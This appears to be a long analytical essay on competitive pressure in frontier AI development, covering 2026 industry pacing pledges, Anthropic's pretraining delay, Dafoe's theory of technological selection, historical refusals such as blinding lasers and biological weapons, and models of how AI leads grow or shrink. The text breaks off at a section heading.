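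On 12 September, *We Must Pace the Frontier* (Amodei, 2026) called for urgent action because of AI's growing role in its own development and the attack on Hugging Face. It proposed that every frontier company give outside evaluators the same kind of access as employees, that companies in democratic countries agree on safety standards and limits on speed, and that governments then seek a global arrangement. Anthropic immediately committed to admitting outside evaluators, but not to any limit on speed.

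If Anthropic fears its rivals, it makes sense for the company to act alone on evaluators but coordinate with those rivals on speed. Evaluators may embarrass a company, but they don't necessarily slow it down. Amodei also wrote that some kinds of coordination would be legally difficult without government help, presumably because competition law restricts agreements between rivals to hold back products.

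Berkowitz (2026) reports in *AI's most powerful CEOs hit the brakes* that the four biggest AI companies responded within nine hours by endorsing a slower pace. Altman promised to match the commitment on evaluators. Mark Zuckerberg of Meta was less enthusiastic. On 15 September he implied that the industry did not need a general slowdown, and pointed out that Meta had already delayed one of its Muse models over safety and security concerns.

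Altman's promise looks like an example of what Amodei calls a "race to the top", in which one company's good practice puts pressure on the others to copy it. Amodei says he asks new recruits to tell the companies they turned down which of Anthropic's practices attracted them, and that those companies soon take an interest. He bases this on his own experience and gives no figures. Mowshowitz, in *On Dario's Second Pacing the Frontier Essay*, objects that Anthropic pulls its rivals towards more powerful AI as well as better safety. Amodei concedes that being in the lead speeds up the whole field.

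Huamani and Chan (2026), in *AI rivals found rare agreement on safety*, listed competition at home and abroad, the pursuit of profit and President Trump's opposition among the obstacles to a joint slowdown. Anthropic and OpenAI had both been preparing to sell shares, though OpenAI said it would not do so in 2026 while it worked on safety.

On 29 September, Trump and the heads of Anthropic, Google, Meta, Nvidia, OpenAI and xAI signed the White House Accord on Super Intelligence. The companies agreed to internal controls, an outside auditor and a board committee to oversee safety. No court can enforce the accord, and Gan doesn't expect it to slow the race. It may still help if auditors give companies a reliable way to check on each other, which any lasting agreement on speed would need.

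The leading companies kept releasing new models after September. Anthropic had released Opus 5.5 ten days after Amodei's essay, and it released Fable 5.2 and Mythos 5.2 on 9 November. Actualno's *Страх от загуба на контрол* (2026) reports that Anthropic and OpenAI defended their releases by saying that they meant to moderate the pace, not stop. Neither company had broken a promise, because neither had named a speed or a date, but the September statements therefore gave outsiders nothing to measure the companies against.

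### Anthropic's six weeks

Anthropic alone made the first firm commitment on speed. In his November essay, Amodei announced that the company had postponed its next model's pretraining, the first and most expensive stage, from November to January. He said that no accident had caused the delay, and that Anthropic wanted better protection against theft of the model and better alignment, meaning a closer match between its behaviour and human intentions. Anthropic will wait longer if he isn't satisfied by January.

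Six weeks is a substantial delay in this industry, because American companies are rarely more than a few months apart, according to Amodei. If Anthropic were three months ahead, a six-week delay would erase about half its lead. The actual loss should be smaller. UA.News' *OpenAI and Anthropic Call for a Slowdown in AI Development* (2026) notes that smaller-scale research continues during the delay and will make up for part of it. Anthropic has also moved dozens of technical staff to safety and security work, and more than 100 others will follow. If they stay there, the move could slow Anthropic down for longer than the delay itself.

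The decision suggests that a company can be more cautious than its written policies require. Under version 3.0 of its Responsible Scaling Policy, Anthropic no longer promised to pause if it lacked a significant lead, and Mowshowitz took its prospectus to mean that it would not slow down on its own. A month later, Anthropic said it was slowing down on its own. But a company can reverse a voluntary decision at any time, and Amodei describes these measures as experiments, not permanent commitments.

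Tech Trenches doubts that the delay means much. Nobody outside Anthropic saw the original start date or will see when pretraining begins. The prospectus had already mentioned a delay of "more than a month" in its risk section, so Anthropic first presented the delay to investors as a cost and later to the public as an act of leadership. The blog accepts that the schedule did change, because a false statement in a prospectus has legal consequences. Anthropic's embedded evaluators, who have started work, could in principle check the dates, if Anthropic lets them publish their findings.

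Investors did not appear to punish the company. Its shares, which had been trading since 19 November, rose 15.9% on the day of the essay. The rise is weak evidence that markets reward caution, because anyone who had read the prospectus already knew about the delay, and because an index provider was adding the shares to its indexes that day, which forced some funds to buy them.

Other companies asked for limits on the same day. Altman and OpenAI's president, Greg Brockman, proposed shared, flexible limits on how far AI may surpass human intelligence. Companies would have to prove their safeguards before crossing each threshold. Demis Hassabis, who chairs Google DeepMind, endorsed the British prime minister's call for a global pact to keep humans in control. Amodei wanted the US government to be able to block the training or release of models that pass certain thresholds without matching improvements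 in safety. Neither he nor OpenAI said where the thresholds should be.

Companies caught in a prisoner's dilemma have reason to ask for a common rule, but so do large companies that want to keep out small ones. David Sacks, who co-chairs the president's council on science and technology, called Amodei's plan "regulatory capture", because big developers can absorb the fixed costs of compliance more easily than start-ups can. Amodei answers that the rules should apply only to frontier companies, which would spare most start-ups but not those that hope to reach the frontier. His company's delay is a reason to take the request more seriously, since a firm that only wanted to burden its rivals would not have needed to wait first.

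According to Ya Libnan, eleven weeks after Amodei's first essay the United States had passed no new law on the subject, and nobody was enforcing the companies' promises.

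## Selection among states and the technologies they refused

The longest delay an AI company accepted in 2026 lasted a few months. States have done without useful technologies for decades and sometimes centuries, so their history is a better test of whether competition eventually forces adoption.

In "On Technological Determinism" (2015), the political scientist Allan Dafoe, who later joined Google DeepMind, set out a theory of how competition between states drives them to adopt new technologies. Technological determinism is the view that technology develops largely by its own logic and shapes society. Critics of this view often say that a new technology merely opens a door. Dafoe replied in an interview with 80,000 Hours, a careers organisation, that "it's military–economic competition that forces us through".

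### How selection works

Some tools and ways of living help a society to feed more people, raise more money or win more battles. Its neighbours then lose land and trade to it unless they copy its methods. The methods spread by conquest or imitation, whether or not anybody likes the life that comes with them. Bertram makes a similar argument in *International Competition in Historical Materialism*, that better technology raises a society's chance of surviving competition, which allows for many exceptions.

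Selection by conquest alone can be extremely slow. Suppose 1% of societies initially use a new method, each society fights one randomly chosen society per century, and the winner imposes its methods on the loser.

| Chance that a society with the method beats one without it | Share using it after two centuries | Time until more than half use it |
|---|---|---|
| 60% | 1.4% | 2,500 years |
| 75% | 2.2% | 1,100 years |
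| 90% | 3.2% | 800 years |

The middle column helps explain why the modern world doesn't look like the product of ruthless selection. In *Will Humanity Choose Its Future?*, Assadi argues that technology has recently changed too fast for any one set of institutions to displace all the others. By the time selection begins to favour one way of organising an army, a new weapon has changed which way is best.

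Imitation and foresight change states much faster than defeat in war does. Dafoe calls this "vicarious selection", a term he borrows from a historian of aviation. Engineers test a wing in a wind tunnel so that they don't have to crash aeroplanes, and a government can likewise imagine a war and reform its army before losing one. Since wars are rare, the theory is more plausible if states can adapt without fighting, but it is also harder to test. A ministry that buys new guns in peacetime may fear a neighbour or just admire modern things, and Dafoe grants that an observer could attribute the purchase to ideology.

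The theory also applies only where rivals can reach each other, the advantage is big enough to matter and there is plenty of time. The people of the Andaman Islands kept hunting and gathering for thousands of years because farmers had no ships that could reach them. Dafoe thinks military competition has weakened considerably in the modern era, though politicians can still win support for a reform by warning that a rival is getting ahead. Even a society that defeats all its neighbours may not last, because it can exhaust its own soil.

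Even with rivals nearby, a country may keep an inefficient arrangement for decades. In an example Dafoe takes from the historian Thomas Hughes, Britain kept many small local electricity systems, which suited its attachment to local government, until war made their inefficiency too great to accept. In 1926, after the First World War had shown the weaknesses of the small systems, Parliament created the board that built the national grid, though Dafoe dated the change to the Second World War in the interview.

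### People in the room

Constructivist historians and sociologists object that close study always shows outcomes being determined by people with ideas and interests, rather than by technology or competition. Early bicycle makers, for example, had competing ideas of what a bicycle should be, and nobody knew in advance which would prevail.

Dafoe replies that what a researcher finds depends on the scale of the study. Someone who watches a pond for an hour will explain its ripples by wind and thrown stones, while someone who records the sea's level for a month will notice that it follows the Moon. Both are right, and the first has no grounds for dismissing the second. However, the comparison makes his theory seem slightly more precise than it is. Astronomers can predict a high tide to the minute, but Dafoe's theory gives no date by which a society must adopt a technology or lose its independence.

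Other critics worry about the political effects of believing that technologies are unavoidable. Dotson (2015) examines how people come to hold this belief and connects it with a bias against democratic control. The belief may still be true, since voters may dislike a pressure that is real. But it can also help create that pressure. In Fudenberg and Tirole's model, two firms may race or wait depending on what each expects the other to do. Similarly, two governments that both think a weapon is inevitable will probably both build it.

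### Japan after 1853

Dafoe's main case is Japan, because it stayed apart from the industrialising world for so long and then changed so abruptly. The Tokugawa shoguns, military rulers from 1603, allowed very little foreign contact. They could safely let their weapons fall behind because they had ended Japan's civil wars and the sea protected them from other states.

In July 1853 Commodore Matthew Perry of the US Navy arrived with four warships to demand that Japan open its ports. Two of them were steamers, which could travel against the wind. Perry said he would return for an answer with more ships. When he did, in 1854, the shogunate signed a treaty that opened two ports to American ships. The shogunate fell in 1868, and the new Meiji government sent missions abroad, introduced conscription and abolished the privileges of the samurai, the warrior class. Japan defeated China in 1895 and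 Russia in 1905.

This fits Dafoe's mechanism well. Industrial countries had developed different methods that gave them overwhelming force, and Japan copied those methods under threat of conquest. The sea had delayed this pressure only until foreign steamships crossed it.

Japan had started to react before Perry came. In 1842, after Britain had beaten China in the first Opium War, the shogunate dropped its standing order to fire on foreign ships. By 1850 the domain of Saga, which helped guard Nagasaki, had built a furnace to make iron cannon. These decisions look like vicarious selection, since the Japanese were learning from China's defeat.

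The constructivists can explain other parts of the story better. Japanese factions fought over who would govern the country and what to copy from the West, and Perry's guns did not decide either question. The Meiji reformers also adopted Western haircuts and clothes, which had no military value. They couldn't tell which Western practices had produced the West's success.

China had met the same pressure earlier. *Best Practices and Elite Belief* (2025), which compares the two countries, notes that the Qing dynasty had inherited a large, populous and wealthy state. It still modernised less thoroughly than Japan and lost to it. Foreign competition therefore made it harmful for either country to stand still, but didn't determine which of them would reform. Selection of Dafoe's kind can operate even when some states fail to adapt, as long as those states lose ground.

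### Whether humanity will choose its future

Assadi asks where such a process leads if it continues. He calls a future "evolutionary" if competition takes the world in a direction almost nobody would have chosen. Such a future might be good or bad.

His historical example is farming. Farming feeds more people per acre than hunting and gathering, so farmers outnumbered hunter-gatherers and tended to win when they fought over land. Yet early farmers were more malnourished and had more disease. The geographer Jared Diamond called the adoption of farming the worst mistake in human history. Assadi objects that it wasn't a mistake, because nobody chose it on humanity's behalf. Schmachtenberger's story about the plough was a thought experiment, but skeletons and genetic evidence support the general picture here. Archaeologists still debate how much farming spread by migration and how much by imitation.

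In Assadi's view, three things could each prevent an evolutionary future.

A world government could ban a practice that helps its users and harms everyone else. States might form one gradually by giving up powers to international bodies, or one country might conquer the rest. Assadi points out that the Industrial Revolution raised Britain from about 1% of world output to about 15%, and suggests that a similar acceleration could take a country from 15% to perhaps 95%. If "similar" means the same growth relative to the rest of the world, the country would reach only about 76%, though that might still be enough to conquer the others. But a world government could become a tyranny, and it would have no foreign rivals to expose its failures or attract its subjects.

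Strong coordination among states could achieve the same without a ruler. In the 1970s, fishermen in Alanya, Turkey, drew lots for numbered fishing spots and moved along one spot each day, so everyone got a turn at the best ones. They enforced the rule themselves. States find this harder because they can seldom check whether others are keeping their promises or bind their own future governments. They could deposit money that they would lose if they cheated. Technology might also help with inspection, but it can help cheats too. Entrants in a 2015 programming contest had to write nuclear warhead-inspection software that looked sound but secretly allowed cheating. The winning program could accept an object with very little nuclear material as a real warhead, so a country could have claimed credit for dismantling weapons that it had kept.

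If defence became much easier than attack, groups could ignore their rivals and live as they liked. Sandberg writes in *Differential Technology Development* that during China's Warring States period, followers of the philosopher Mo Zi taught cities how to withstand sieges in order to make aggressive war impractical. The state of Qin still conquered all the others by 221 BC. Assadi mentions that distance could eventually protect groups from their rivals, because in tens of billions of years the expansion of the universe will put groups of galaxies permanently out of each other's reach.

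Assadi then turns the three conditions into a calculation. Suppose a reader gives a 70% chance that there will be no world government, a 60% chance that there will then be no strong coordination either, and a 50% chance that defence won't have a strong advantage if both are missing. The chance that all three are missing is

0.7 × 0.6 × 0.5 = 21%.

If an evolutionary future is certain in that case, its probability is at least 21%, leaving aside the chance of extinction. It may be higher, because even a world government could fail to control competition. To get the minimum below 1%, a reader would have to consider each condition nearly 80% likely, given that the earlier ones had failed. Assadi concludes that only someone with very confident beliefs about the future can dismiss the possibility of an evolutionary one.

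The weak point is the claim that competition without any of the three conditions is certain to produce an unwanted future. It might still produce outcomes that many people would have chosen, as it has with cheap food and clothing. Assadi observes that constitutions and religions have lasted for centuries without obviously being the most competitive available. If the chance of an unwanted future under these conditions is only 50%, the 21% falls to about 10%.

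### Values that cost something to keep

Dafoe calls the harm that such a future might do "value erosion". Bostrom had described an extreme version in 2004, in which beings who spend time on art and friendship lose out to beings who don't. A group can lose out even if what it values slows its growth only slightly. Suppose two groups start with equal output, and one devotes resources to festivals, so its economy grows 0.2 percentage points a year more slowly. Its share of their combined output falls to 45% after a century, 12% after a thousand years and 0.25% after three thousand.

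A shrinking share doesn't by itself end the festivals, since the group may be richer than ever. The festivals end if the larger group takes the smaller group's land or attracts its members away. Some values that require sacrifice also help a group compete. For example, people who keep their promises even at a loss find it easier to borrow and trade. Assadi claims only that what helps a group survive and what makes its life good are different properties, so there's no reason to expect them always to coincide.

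He thinks erosion could work in two ways. Technology might eventually stop changing, which would give selection unlimited time to favour whatever is most competitive. Or competition might change what people want, so that whoever finally has the power to choose the future already has different values. His example is digital minds that can copy and modify themselves. The ones that worked hardest would multiply, and they might lose any trait that didn't help them at work, possibly including consciousness. Advanced AI could also prevent erosion if people gave it fixed goals and the job of enforcing them, because it wouldn't have to die and be replaced by successors who disagreed.

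Assadi doesn't recommend rushing to prevent any of this. If competition leaves people little control over history, trying to take control may well fail, and trying to form a world government could bring about the tyranny.

### Five refusals

Bostrom's "technological completion conjecture" goes further than Dafoe's theory. As Sandberg quotes it, the conjecture is that people will eventually obtain every important basic capability that any possible technology could give them, unless research and development effectively stop. Sandberg mentions a calculating machine that Charles Babbage envisaged in the 1820s. Engineers had built most of it by 1991.

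The conjecture sets no deadline, so no refusal so far can refute it. It also covers only capability, not deployment. That distinction is reassuring for most technologies, but Sandberg worries about deadly ones that a small group could build cheaply, because a single user would be enough to cause the harm.

The third step of Shelton's argument, that an advantage creates pressure to deploy, is easier to test. A state's refusal counts against it only if the technology would have given that state a real advantage.

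**Blinding lasers.** In 1995 states agreed a protocol banning laser weapons designed to cause permanent blindness, and it came into force in 1998. According to the Red Cross, this was the first time since the 1868 ban on exploding bullets that states had outlawed a weapon of military interest before its first use in battle. A Chinese company was already advertising a blinding laser, and the American army was developing one, which it cancelled. Revulsion and law were enough to sustain the ban because armies gave up little by accepting it. A soldier who can aim a laser at an enemy's eyes can usually shoot him, and the protocol still allowed lasers that dazzle people temporarily or disable sensors.

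The United States renounced biological weapons in 1969, and a treaty banning them took effect in 1975. Germs are slow and unpredictable on a battlefield and can infect the side that releases them. A country with nuclear weapons had little need of them, and good reason to discourage poorer countries from acquiring a cheap alternative. The treaty did not provide for inspections. The Soviet Union signed it but secretly expanded its programme, which came to employ tens of thousands of people. In 1979 anthrax escaped from a military plant in Sverdlovsk and killed at least 66 people. The Soviet government blamed bad meat, and Russia did not admit to the programme until 1992.

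This case is better evidence of pressure to deploy than the others, because the Soviet Union, one of the two strongest rivals, thought the capability worth having even though it had promised to give it up. Yet the programme seems to have brought the Soviet Union little, since a weapon can't deter rivals who don't know about it. The United States also didn't resume its own programme, even after defectors had described the Soviet one. Chemical weapons are covered by a treaty with inspectors, and Sandberg considers its enforcement fairly effective, although several states have broken the ban on using them.

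Most countries condemned or banned human cloning after Scottish scientists announced in 1997 that they had cloned Dolly the sheep. The scientists had needed 277 attempts to produce one lamb, a failure rate that nobody could defend with human babies. Sandberg thinks the bans succeeded mainly because demand was low. A government or company would gain nothing from a cloned child that it couldn't get from any other child, and it would have to wait about twenty years for the clone to grow up. But some parents do want to change their children's genes, and in 2018 the Chinese scientist He Jiankui announced the birth of twins whose genes he had edited. China imprisoned him, and the practice has not spread.

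The American government stopped funding its own supersonic airliner in 1971 and banned civil supersonic flight over land in 1973 because of the noise. Britain and France went ahead with Concorde, but only 14 entered regular service, and the last retired in 2003. If a supersonic flight saves four hours and costs $2,000 more than an ordinary one, only passengers who value an hour at more than $500 will buy a ticket. Supersonic airliners therefore failed mainly because too few passengers would pay the higher fare, although the ban contributed by closing many of the routes on which they might have been profitable.

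**Firearms in Japan.** Dafoe says that the Tokugawa shoguns gathered the country's gunsmiths in one place and paid them not to make guns, until the Japanese had forgotten how. Noel Perrin's book *Giving Up the Gun* (1979) made a similar story famous, but historians of Japan have raised serious doubts about it. The shogunate and the domains kept their arsenals, and David Howell, in "The Social Life of Firearms in Tokugawa Japan" (2009), describes a countryside where farmers commonly owned guns to protect their crops from animals. The Japanese kept their guns but mostly did without better ones, which they had little reason to want during two centuries of peace. That agrees with Dafoe's theory, which predicts no pressure where there are no rivals, but it isn't an example of a people renouncing a weapon they needed.

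Other famous refusals have similar problems. Sandberg finds little evidence for a comprehensive Ottoman ban on printing, and suspects that Europeans told the story to explain the empire's supposed backwardness.

### When people gave up something useful

These five cases suggest that refusal is easy only when the product is poor, but there are better counterexamples. The research group AI Impacts studies "resisted technological temptations", cases where people had a strong incentive to use a technology but held back. Its case studies include nuclear power, geoengineering (deliberate intervention in the climate) and trials that infect volunteers to test vaccines. Katja Grace, who co-founded the group, gives another example in "Let's Think About Slowing Down AI" (2022). American regulators barred human trials of vaccines against group A streptococcus from the 1970s to the 2000s, although the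 bacterium kills about 500,000 people a year.

Another of Assadi's examples is nuclear power, which many countries restrict more heavily than fossil fuels even though it is generally safer. He admits that the example is controversial, and in some places nuclear plants have been too expensive. But countries that shut down working reactors gave up something valuable, and they remained independent and rich.

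These states could refuse the technologies because their losses didn't keep growing. If one of two equal countries permanently gives up 1% of its income, its share of their combined income drops from 50% to 49.7% and stays there. The group with the festivals eventually lost much more because it gave up a little growth every year. Canada banned margarine for most of the years between 1886 and 1949, largely to please its dairy industry, and no foreign power took advantage. Refusal is much harder when a technology speeds up the growth of everything else, or when falling slightly behind means losing a war.

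An agreement can also remove the disadvantage of refusing. CFCs, gases used in refrigerators and spray cans, were cheap and worked well, but they damaged the ozone layer. Countries phased them out together under the Montreal Protocol of 1987. A handful of chemical companies made most of the world's supply and could develop substitutes, and the protocol restricted trade with countries that stayed outside it. A firm that gave up CFCs therefore didn't have to compete for long with firms that hadn't.

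Sandberg's survey suggests that bans work best when a technology needs large, visible equipment, when few people want it, and when one body can decide on the ban and enforce it. Governments have been able to slow the spread of nuclear weapons partly because enriching uranium takes a large, conspicuous plant. In the 1990s the US government tried to restrict the export of strong encryption and largely failed, because anyone could copy the code. Sandberg also finds that bans stop research and commerce more easily than use, because scientists need grants and companies fear lawsuits, while drug smugglers are already breaking the law.

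None of the bans he examined was fully effective. But most technologies change a society only when many people use them, and even an imperfect ban can prevent that.

### Refusals that left no trace

Nobody can say how often states and firms refuse a useful technology, because a refusal may leave only a memo as evidence, while adoption leaves factories, patents and museums. Suppose people adopt 80 out of 100 advantageous technologies and refuse 20, and historians notice 90% of the adoptions but only a quarter of the refusals. The historians will count 72 adoptions and 5 refusals, and conclude that people refuse about 6% of the time when the true figure is 20%. Matthijs Maas, who studies AI governance, argues in "Paths Untaken" (2022) that technological restraint has been more common than people usually assume.

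Other biases work in the opposite direction. Governments sign treaties most readily about weapons they don't much want, so a list of treaties makes them look more effective than they are. Some refusals are also false. A list of refusals compiled in 1978 might have included the Soviet Union's renunciation of biological weapons, even though it had a secret program to develop them.

A refusal may also turn out to have been a delay. Each of the five depended on circumstances that can change.

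| What people refused | What could end the refusal |
|---|---|
| Blinding lasers | A kind of war in which blinding soldiers works better than shooting them |
| Biological weapons | Germs that spare the attacker, or that a small laboratory can make |
| Human cloning | A safe method, and parents who want it |
| Supersonic airliners | Quieter, cheaper aircraft and an end to the bans on flying over land |
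| Better guns in Japan | A stronger rival, which arrived in 1853 |

Supersonic airliners may be the next refused technology to return. In June 2025 President Trump ordered the Federal Aviation Administration to lift its ban on supersonic flight over land, 52 years after it took effect.

Even so, a delay can do a lot of good if people use the time. Dafoe gives the example of seat belts, which car makers could have fitted from the beginning. Having them ready would have done more good than delaying cars by a few years. Sandberg recommends speeding up protective technologies so that they arrive before the dangerous ones. He suggests that vaccines could have prevented the epidemics in the Americas if they had existed before Europeans began crossing the oceans. Dafoe likes the idea but doubts that people can apply it often, because someone must foresee two workable paths and where each leads.

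AI may leave states less time to agree on which weapons to refuse. *Preparing for the Intelligence Explosion* (2025) argues that AI could compress a century of technological progress into a decade, while people would still think and negotiate at their usual speed. The protocol on blinding lasers took nearly three years to come into force after states agreed on it. If technology advanced ten times as fast, nearly thirty years' worth of new weapons would appear in that time.

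## What is specific to AI and what is general

An AI company that releases a model because a rival has just released one is in much the same position as Marx's manufacturer, so the mechanism isn't new. Even a technology that helps build its own successor has precedents, since engineers have used machine tools to make better machine tools for more than two centuries. It is less clear whether the pressure is stronger in AI than in other fields, and whether mistakes in AI are harder to reverse.

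The table compares the most advanced AI with four older cases. The entries are rough judgements, not measurements.

| | High-speed trading | Wheat farming | Industrial robots | Major weapons | Advanced AI |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Markets one product serves | One | One | Several, after reprogramming | One | A great many |
| Time rivals need to catch up | Months or years | A season or more | Years | Years or decades | Months |
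| How much the product helps to build its successor | Little | Little | Little | Little | A lot, and increasingly |
| People who could refuse to cooperate | Few | Each farmer | Managers and workers | Soldiers and officials | Fewer as AI does more of the work |
| Where a government could intervene | Exchanges | Seed companies | Robot makers | Weapons plants | A few chip makers and large data centres |
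| How to undo a mistake | Change the exchange's rules | Plant the old seed | Rehire workers | Dismantle the weapons | Withdraw the model, unless anyone can download it |

### One product, many markets

A language model that improves at writing software often improves at drafting contracts and explaining algebra too, so a capability developed for one market soon spreads to others. Law firms and schools then have to respond to a technology that none of their competitors built. By contrast, a faster link between two stock exchanges is of no use to a hospital, so hospitals don't have to respond to it.

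This also makes it more expensive to hold a model back. Suppose a model would earn its developer $10 million in each of eight markets, but misuse in one of them would cost the developer $30 million. The developer wouldn't release the model for that market alone, but if it can only release it in all eight at once, doing so gains it $50 million.

A developer can sometimes separate the markets again, as OpenAI did by making the public version of GPT-6 Astra refuse advanced cyberattack requests. In the example, a filter that completely blocked the dangerous market would raise the gain to $70 million. Real filters miss some misuse, and much of the harm falls on people other than the developer.

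### How fast rivals catch up

Epoch AI, a research organisation, combines the results of many AI tests into a single index. It used the index to compare closed models, which companies keep on their own servers, with open-weight models, which anyone can download and run. From January to May 2026, the best open-weight models were on average four months behind the best closed ones.

For each day in that period, Epoch took the best open model and looked for the latest date on which the leading model was not significantly better. This method counts an open model as having caught up even if it scores slightly lower than the older model. If it has to score higher, the average lag is six months.

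Open models may be further behind the leading models than estimates suggest. Epoch AI notes that open models tend to do worse on private tests, possibly because their developers tune them more aggressively to the public ones, and that leading companies don't release all their best models. *How far behind are open models* suggests that public tests understate the gap by almost a factor of two. In October, Epoch's *Open-weight models* put the lag in cyber capabilities at six to seven months.

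All these figures are small compared with the 15 years that big American steelmakers took to adopt the basic oxygen furnace. A follower also doesn't need to match the leader to win customers. *Are Open Models Catching Up?* (Cloutier, Kan and colleagues, 2026) says that recent open models can do many of the coding tasks that Anthropic built its business on.

When rivals catch up quickly, the reward for developing a capability is smaller, but a developer that already has the capability can be in more of a hurry to deploy it. Suppose a new model earns an extra $100 million a week until rivals match it. A 17-week lead is worth $1.7 billion and a 52-week lead $5.2 billion. If the rivals will arrive on a fixed date whatever the developer does, a six-week delay costs $600 million in both cases, which is 35% of the smaller reward and 12% of the larger one.

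The calculation changes if rivals catch up by studying the model after its release. Delaying the release then delays the rivals too, which postpones the $1.7 billion without reducing it. *The AI Race Isn't Real* (Arbel and Tokson, 2026), an article on the legal site Lawfare, gives some evidence that this happens. OpenAI revealed little about how it had built o1, its first "reasoning" model, but the model's release in September 2024 showed competitors that the approach worked. The Chinese company DeepSeek released a comparable model four months later.

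Rivals can also train their own models on a released model's answers, which is called distillation. Anthropic says three Chinese companies used about 24,000 fraudulent accounts to collect more than 16 million exchanges with its models. A developer that fears this kind of copying has a reason to keep its best model for internal use.

### Whether a lead grows

A lead matters far more if it helps the leader to extend it. Sytsma (2026), in *Decisive Economic Advantage*, a RAND report, models two economic blocs competing to develop and use AGI. The leader is ahead by x in the quality of its technology and by z in how widely its economy uses it. If hardware is plentiful and any initial head start has ended, the two gaps change at the speeds

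x' = bz − px and z' = rx − qz,

where b is how much wider use improves the technology, r is how much better technology encourages wider use, and p and q are the rates at which the gaps close by themselves.

If p and q are positive, both gaps close when b × r is smaller than p × q. The same test determines whether Richardson's arms race settles, except that here the quantities driving each other up are the leader's two advantages rather than two rivals' arms.

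Suppose p and q are both 0.2 and the leader starts 20% ahead in both respects. If b and r are 0.1, its lead in each shrinks to about 2.5% after 20 years. If b and r are 0.3, it ends up with almost four times the follower's level in each. (Sytsma measures the gaps in logarithms.)

A lead can also grow because better AI speeds up research on the next AI. In that case p is negative, and the lead grows even if the leader learns nothing from wider use.

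Sytsma ran 4,000 simulations, drawing the unknown quantities at random from wide ranges. The follower eventually caught up in about a fifth of them. In about half, the leader's income reached 100 times the follower's within 20 years, and 96% of those runs had self-reinforcing research.

These shares depend on the ranges Sytsma chose, so they are not probabilities. The rate at which the technology gap grows by itself was drawn uniformly between −30% and +50% a year. It was positive, meaning research was self-reinforcing, in about five out of eight runs. Roughly 78% of those runs reached the hundredfold gap, compared with about 5% of the others. Someone who gives self-reinforcing research only a 10% chance would therefore expect such a gap about 13% of the time, if the other ranges are right.

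The top of the range is a guess. Sytsma assumes that automated research would make software progress four times as fast, that half of this progress would matter to the wider economy, and that the leader would keep a quarter of the extra speed as a lasting advantage.

Sytsma also assumes that AGI can completely replace human labour, works reliably and stays under control. This leaves out accidents, which stopped OpenAI's training twice in 2026.

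Deployment pressure is stronger if leads grow, because a short delay becomes a longer one. A company that falls six weeks behind will be twelve weeks behind a year later if gaps double every year, but only three weeks behind if they halve. Followers also have reason to act early. In Sytsma's runs with self-reinforcing research, even strong measures to deny the leader chips and hardware prevented the hundredfold gap only 12% of the time if they began after the leader's income reached five times the follower's. The same measures worked 93% of the time in the other runs.

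Arbel and Tokson doubt that self-improvement would produce a permanent lead. They argue that returns to AI research diminish and that hardware and electricity will eventually limit progress, which would give rivals time to catch up. As evidence, they claim that China added more generating capacity in 2024 than the entire American grid has. China actually added about a third of the American total, which was still several times what the United States added that year.

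However, hardware limits may not help the follower. A richer leader can afford to build more data centres, use AI more widely and learn from that use. This loop accounts for 80 of the 82 runs in which the leader in Sytsma's simulations reached a hundredfold gap without self-reinforcing research. But such runs were rare, which supports Arbel and Tokson's view that a permanent lead would depend mostly on AI improving itself.

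### What slows AI down

Much of AI can spread as software, but companies need huge numbers of advanced chips to train the best models. One Dutch company, ASML, makes the machines that print the most advanced chips, and a Taiwanese company, TSMC, makes most of those chips. The largest data centres are also hard to hide. As with uranium enrichment, that would make it easier to enforce a limit on training very large models.

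These bottlenecks make it easier to enforce a common rule, if governments can agree on one, but they don't by themselves reduce the pressure on AI companies. They become less useful as developers find ways to get the same results from fewer chips. An inspector can count the chips in a building but can't tell from the outside whether the chips are training a new model or answering customers' questions.

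Ordinary firms also slow deployment. The computer scientists Arvind Narayanan and Sayash Kapoor argue in "AI as Normal Technology" (2025) that AI will change the economy over decades, as electricity did. Factory owners gained little from electric motors until they had rearranged their buildings and retrained their workers. Narayanan and Kapoor cite a study in which 40% of American adults had used generative AI by August 2024, but for only 0.5% to 3.5% of working hours.

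In the US Census Bureau's survey of businesses, the share using AI rose from about 18% in November 2025 to about 22% in July 2026. If it keeps rising by half a percentage point a month, half of American firms will be using AI in early 2031, though adoption of a new technology often speeds up before it levels off. The survey doesn't measure how much each firm uses AI.

Slow adoption eases the competitive pressure on developers less than one might expect. Cloutier and colleagues put Anthropic's revenue at more than $65 billion a year, at a time when most American firms did not use AI. A minority of customers who use AI heavily, especially to write software, can pay for a fast race among developers while the rest of the economy adopts it slowly.

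### People who can say no

Competitive pressure has usually worked through people, who can refuse to do what it requires. In August 1991 the leaders of a coup in Moscow wanted commandos to storm the Russian parliament, but the commandos refused and the coup collapsed. An AI system doing the commandos' work might not refuse.

*Gradual Disempowerment* (Kulveit, Douglas and colleagues, 2025) argues that economies, cultures and governments serve people fairly well partly because they need people to function. Firms need workers, who spend their wages as customers. Governments need taxpayers and soldiers, so they cannot ignore their citizens entirely. A state funded by oil depends less on its citizens' taxes and often gives them less say. Kulveit and colleagues fear that AI could put many states in a similar position at once, without any AI system seizing power.

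Competition matters in their argument because each organisation that gives up human labour or oversight gains an advantage over those that keep it. Suppose a company's AI makes purchasing decisions. Each error costs $1,000, and having a person check a decision costs $20 and catches every error. Checking saves money as long as the AI is wrong more than 2% of the time. If its error rate falls to 1%, the company saves an average of $10 per decision by dropping the check.

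Now suppose each error also costs other people $5,000. Checking is then worthwhile for society until the error rate falls to 0.33%. Between 0.33% and 2%, every company has a reason to drop a check that is still worthwhile for society. Better AI can therefore make the problem worse at first. At the software firm that He and colleagues studied, automated checks already covered more changes than human reviewers did.

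The researchers call the eventual loss of human influence "effectively irreversible". One reason is that people stop learning skills they expect machines to take over, so nobody may be ready to take the work back. Another reason is that a remedy for one problem can worsen another. If a government taxes AI companies to support people who have lost their jobs, it helps those people but also gains economic power over them, and it no longer needs their taxes.

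Jedlička (2026), in *Why do we need social singularity?*, objects that this account includes only feedback that makes things worse. People who see their influence shrinking may strike, protest or elect a government that restricts AI, and the expectation of very powerful AI could cause upheaval before it exists. Kulveit and colleagues consider resistance but argue that companies would use their growing wealth to weaken it. Neither side measures which force is stronger. The answer probably depends on timing, because strikes become less effective once employers no longer need the workers.

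Whether the loss is irreversible also depends on how people deploy AI. A company can withdraw a model from its own servers within hours, which makes some mistakes easier to correct than a badly placed dam, but it cannot recall an open-weight model that thousands of people have copied.

Users can also make a withdrawal harder. When OpenAI removed GPT-4o from its chatbot in August 2025, many people who had grown attached to it complained, and the company restored it for paying users within days. OpenAI eventually retired the model from the chatbot in February 2026. A hospital or tax office that had reorganised its work around an AI system would find a withdrawal much harder.

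### Whether there is a race to win

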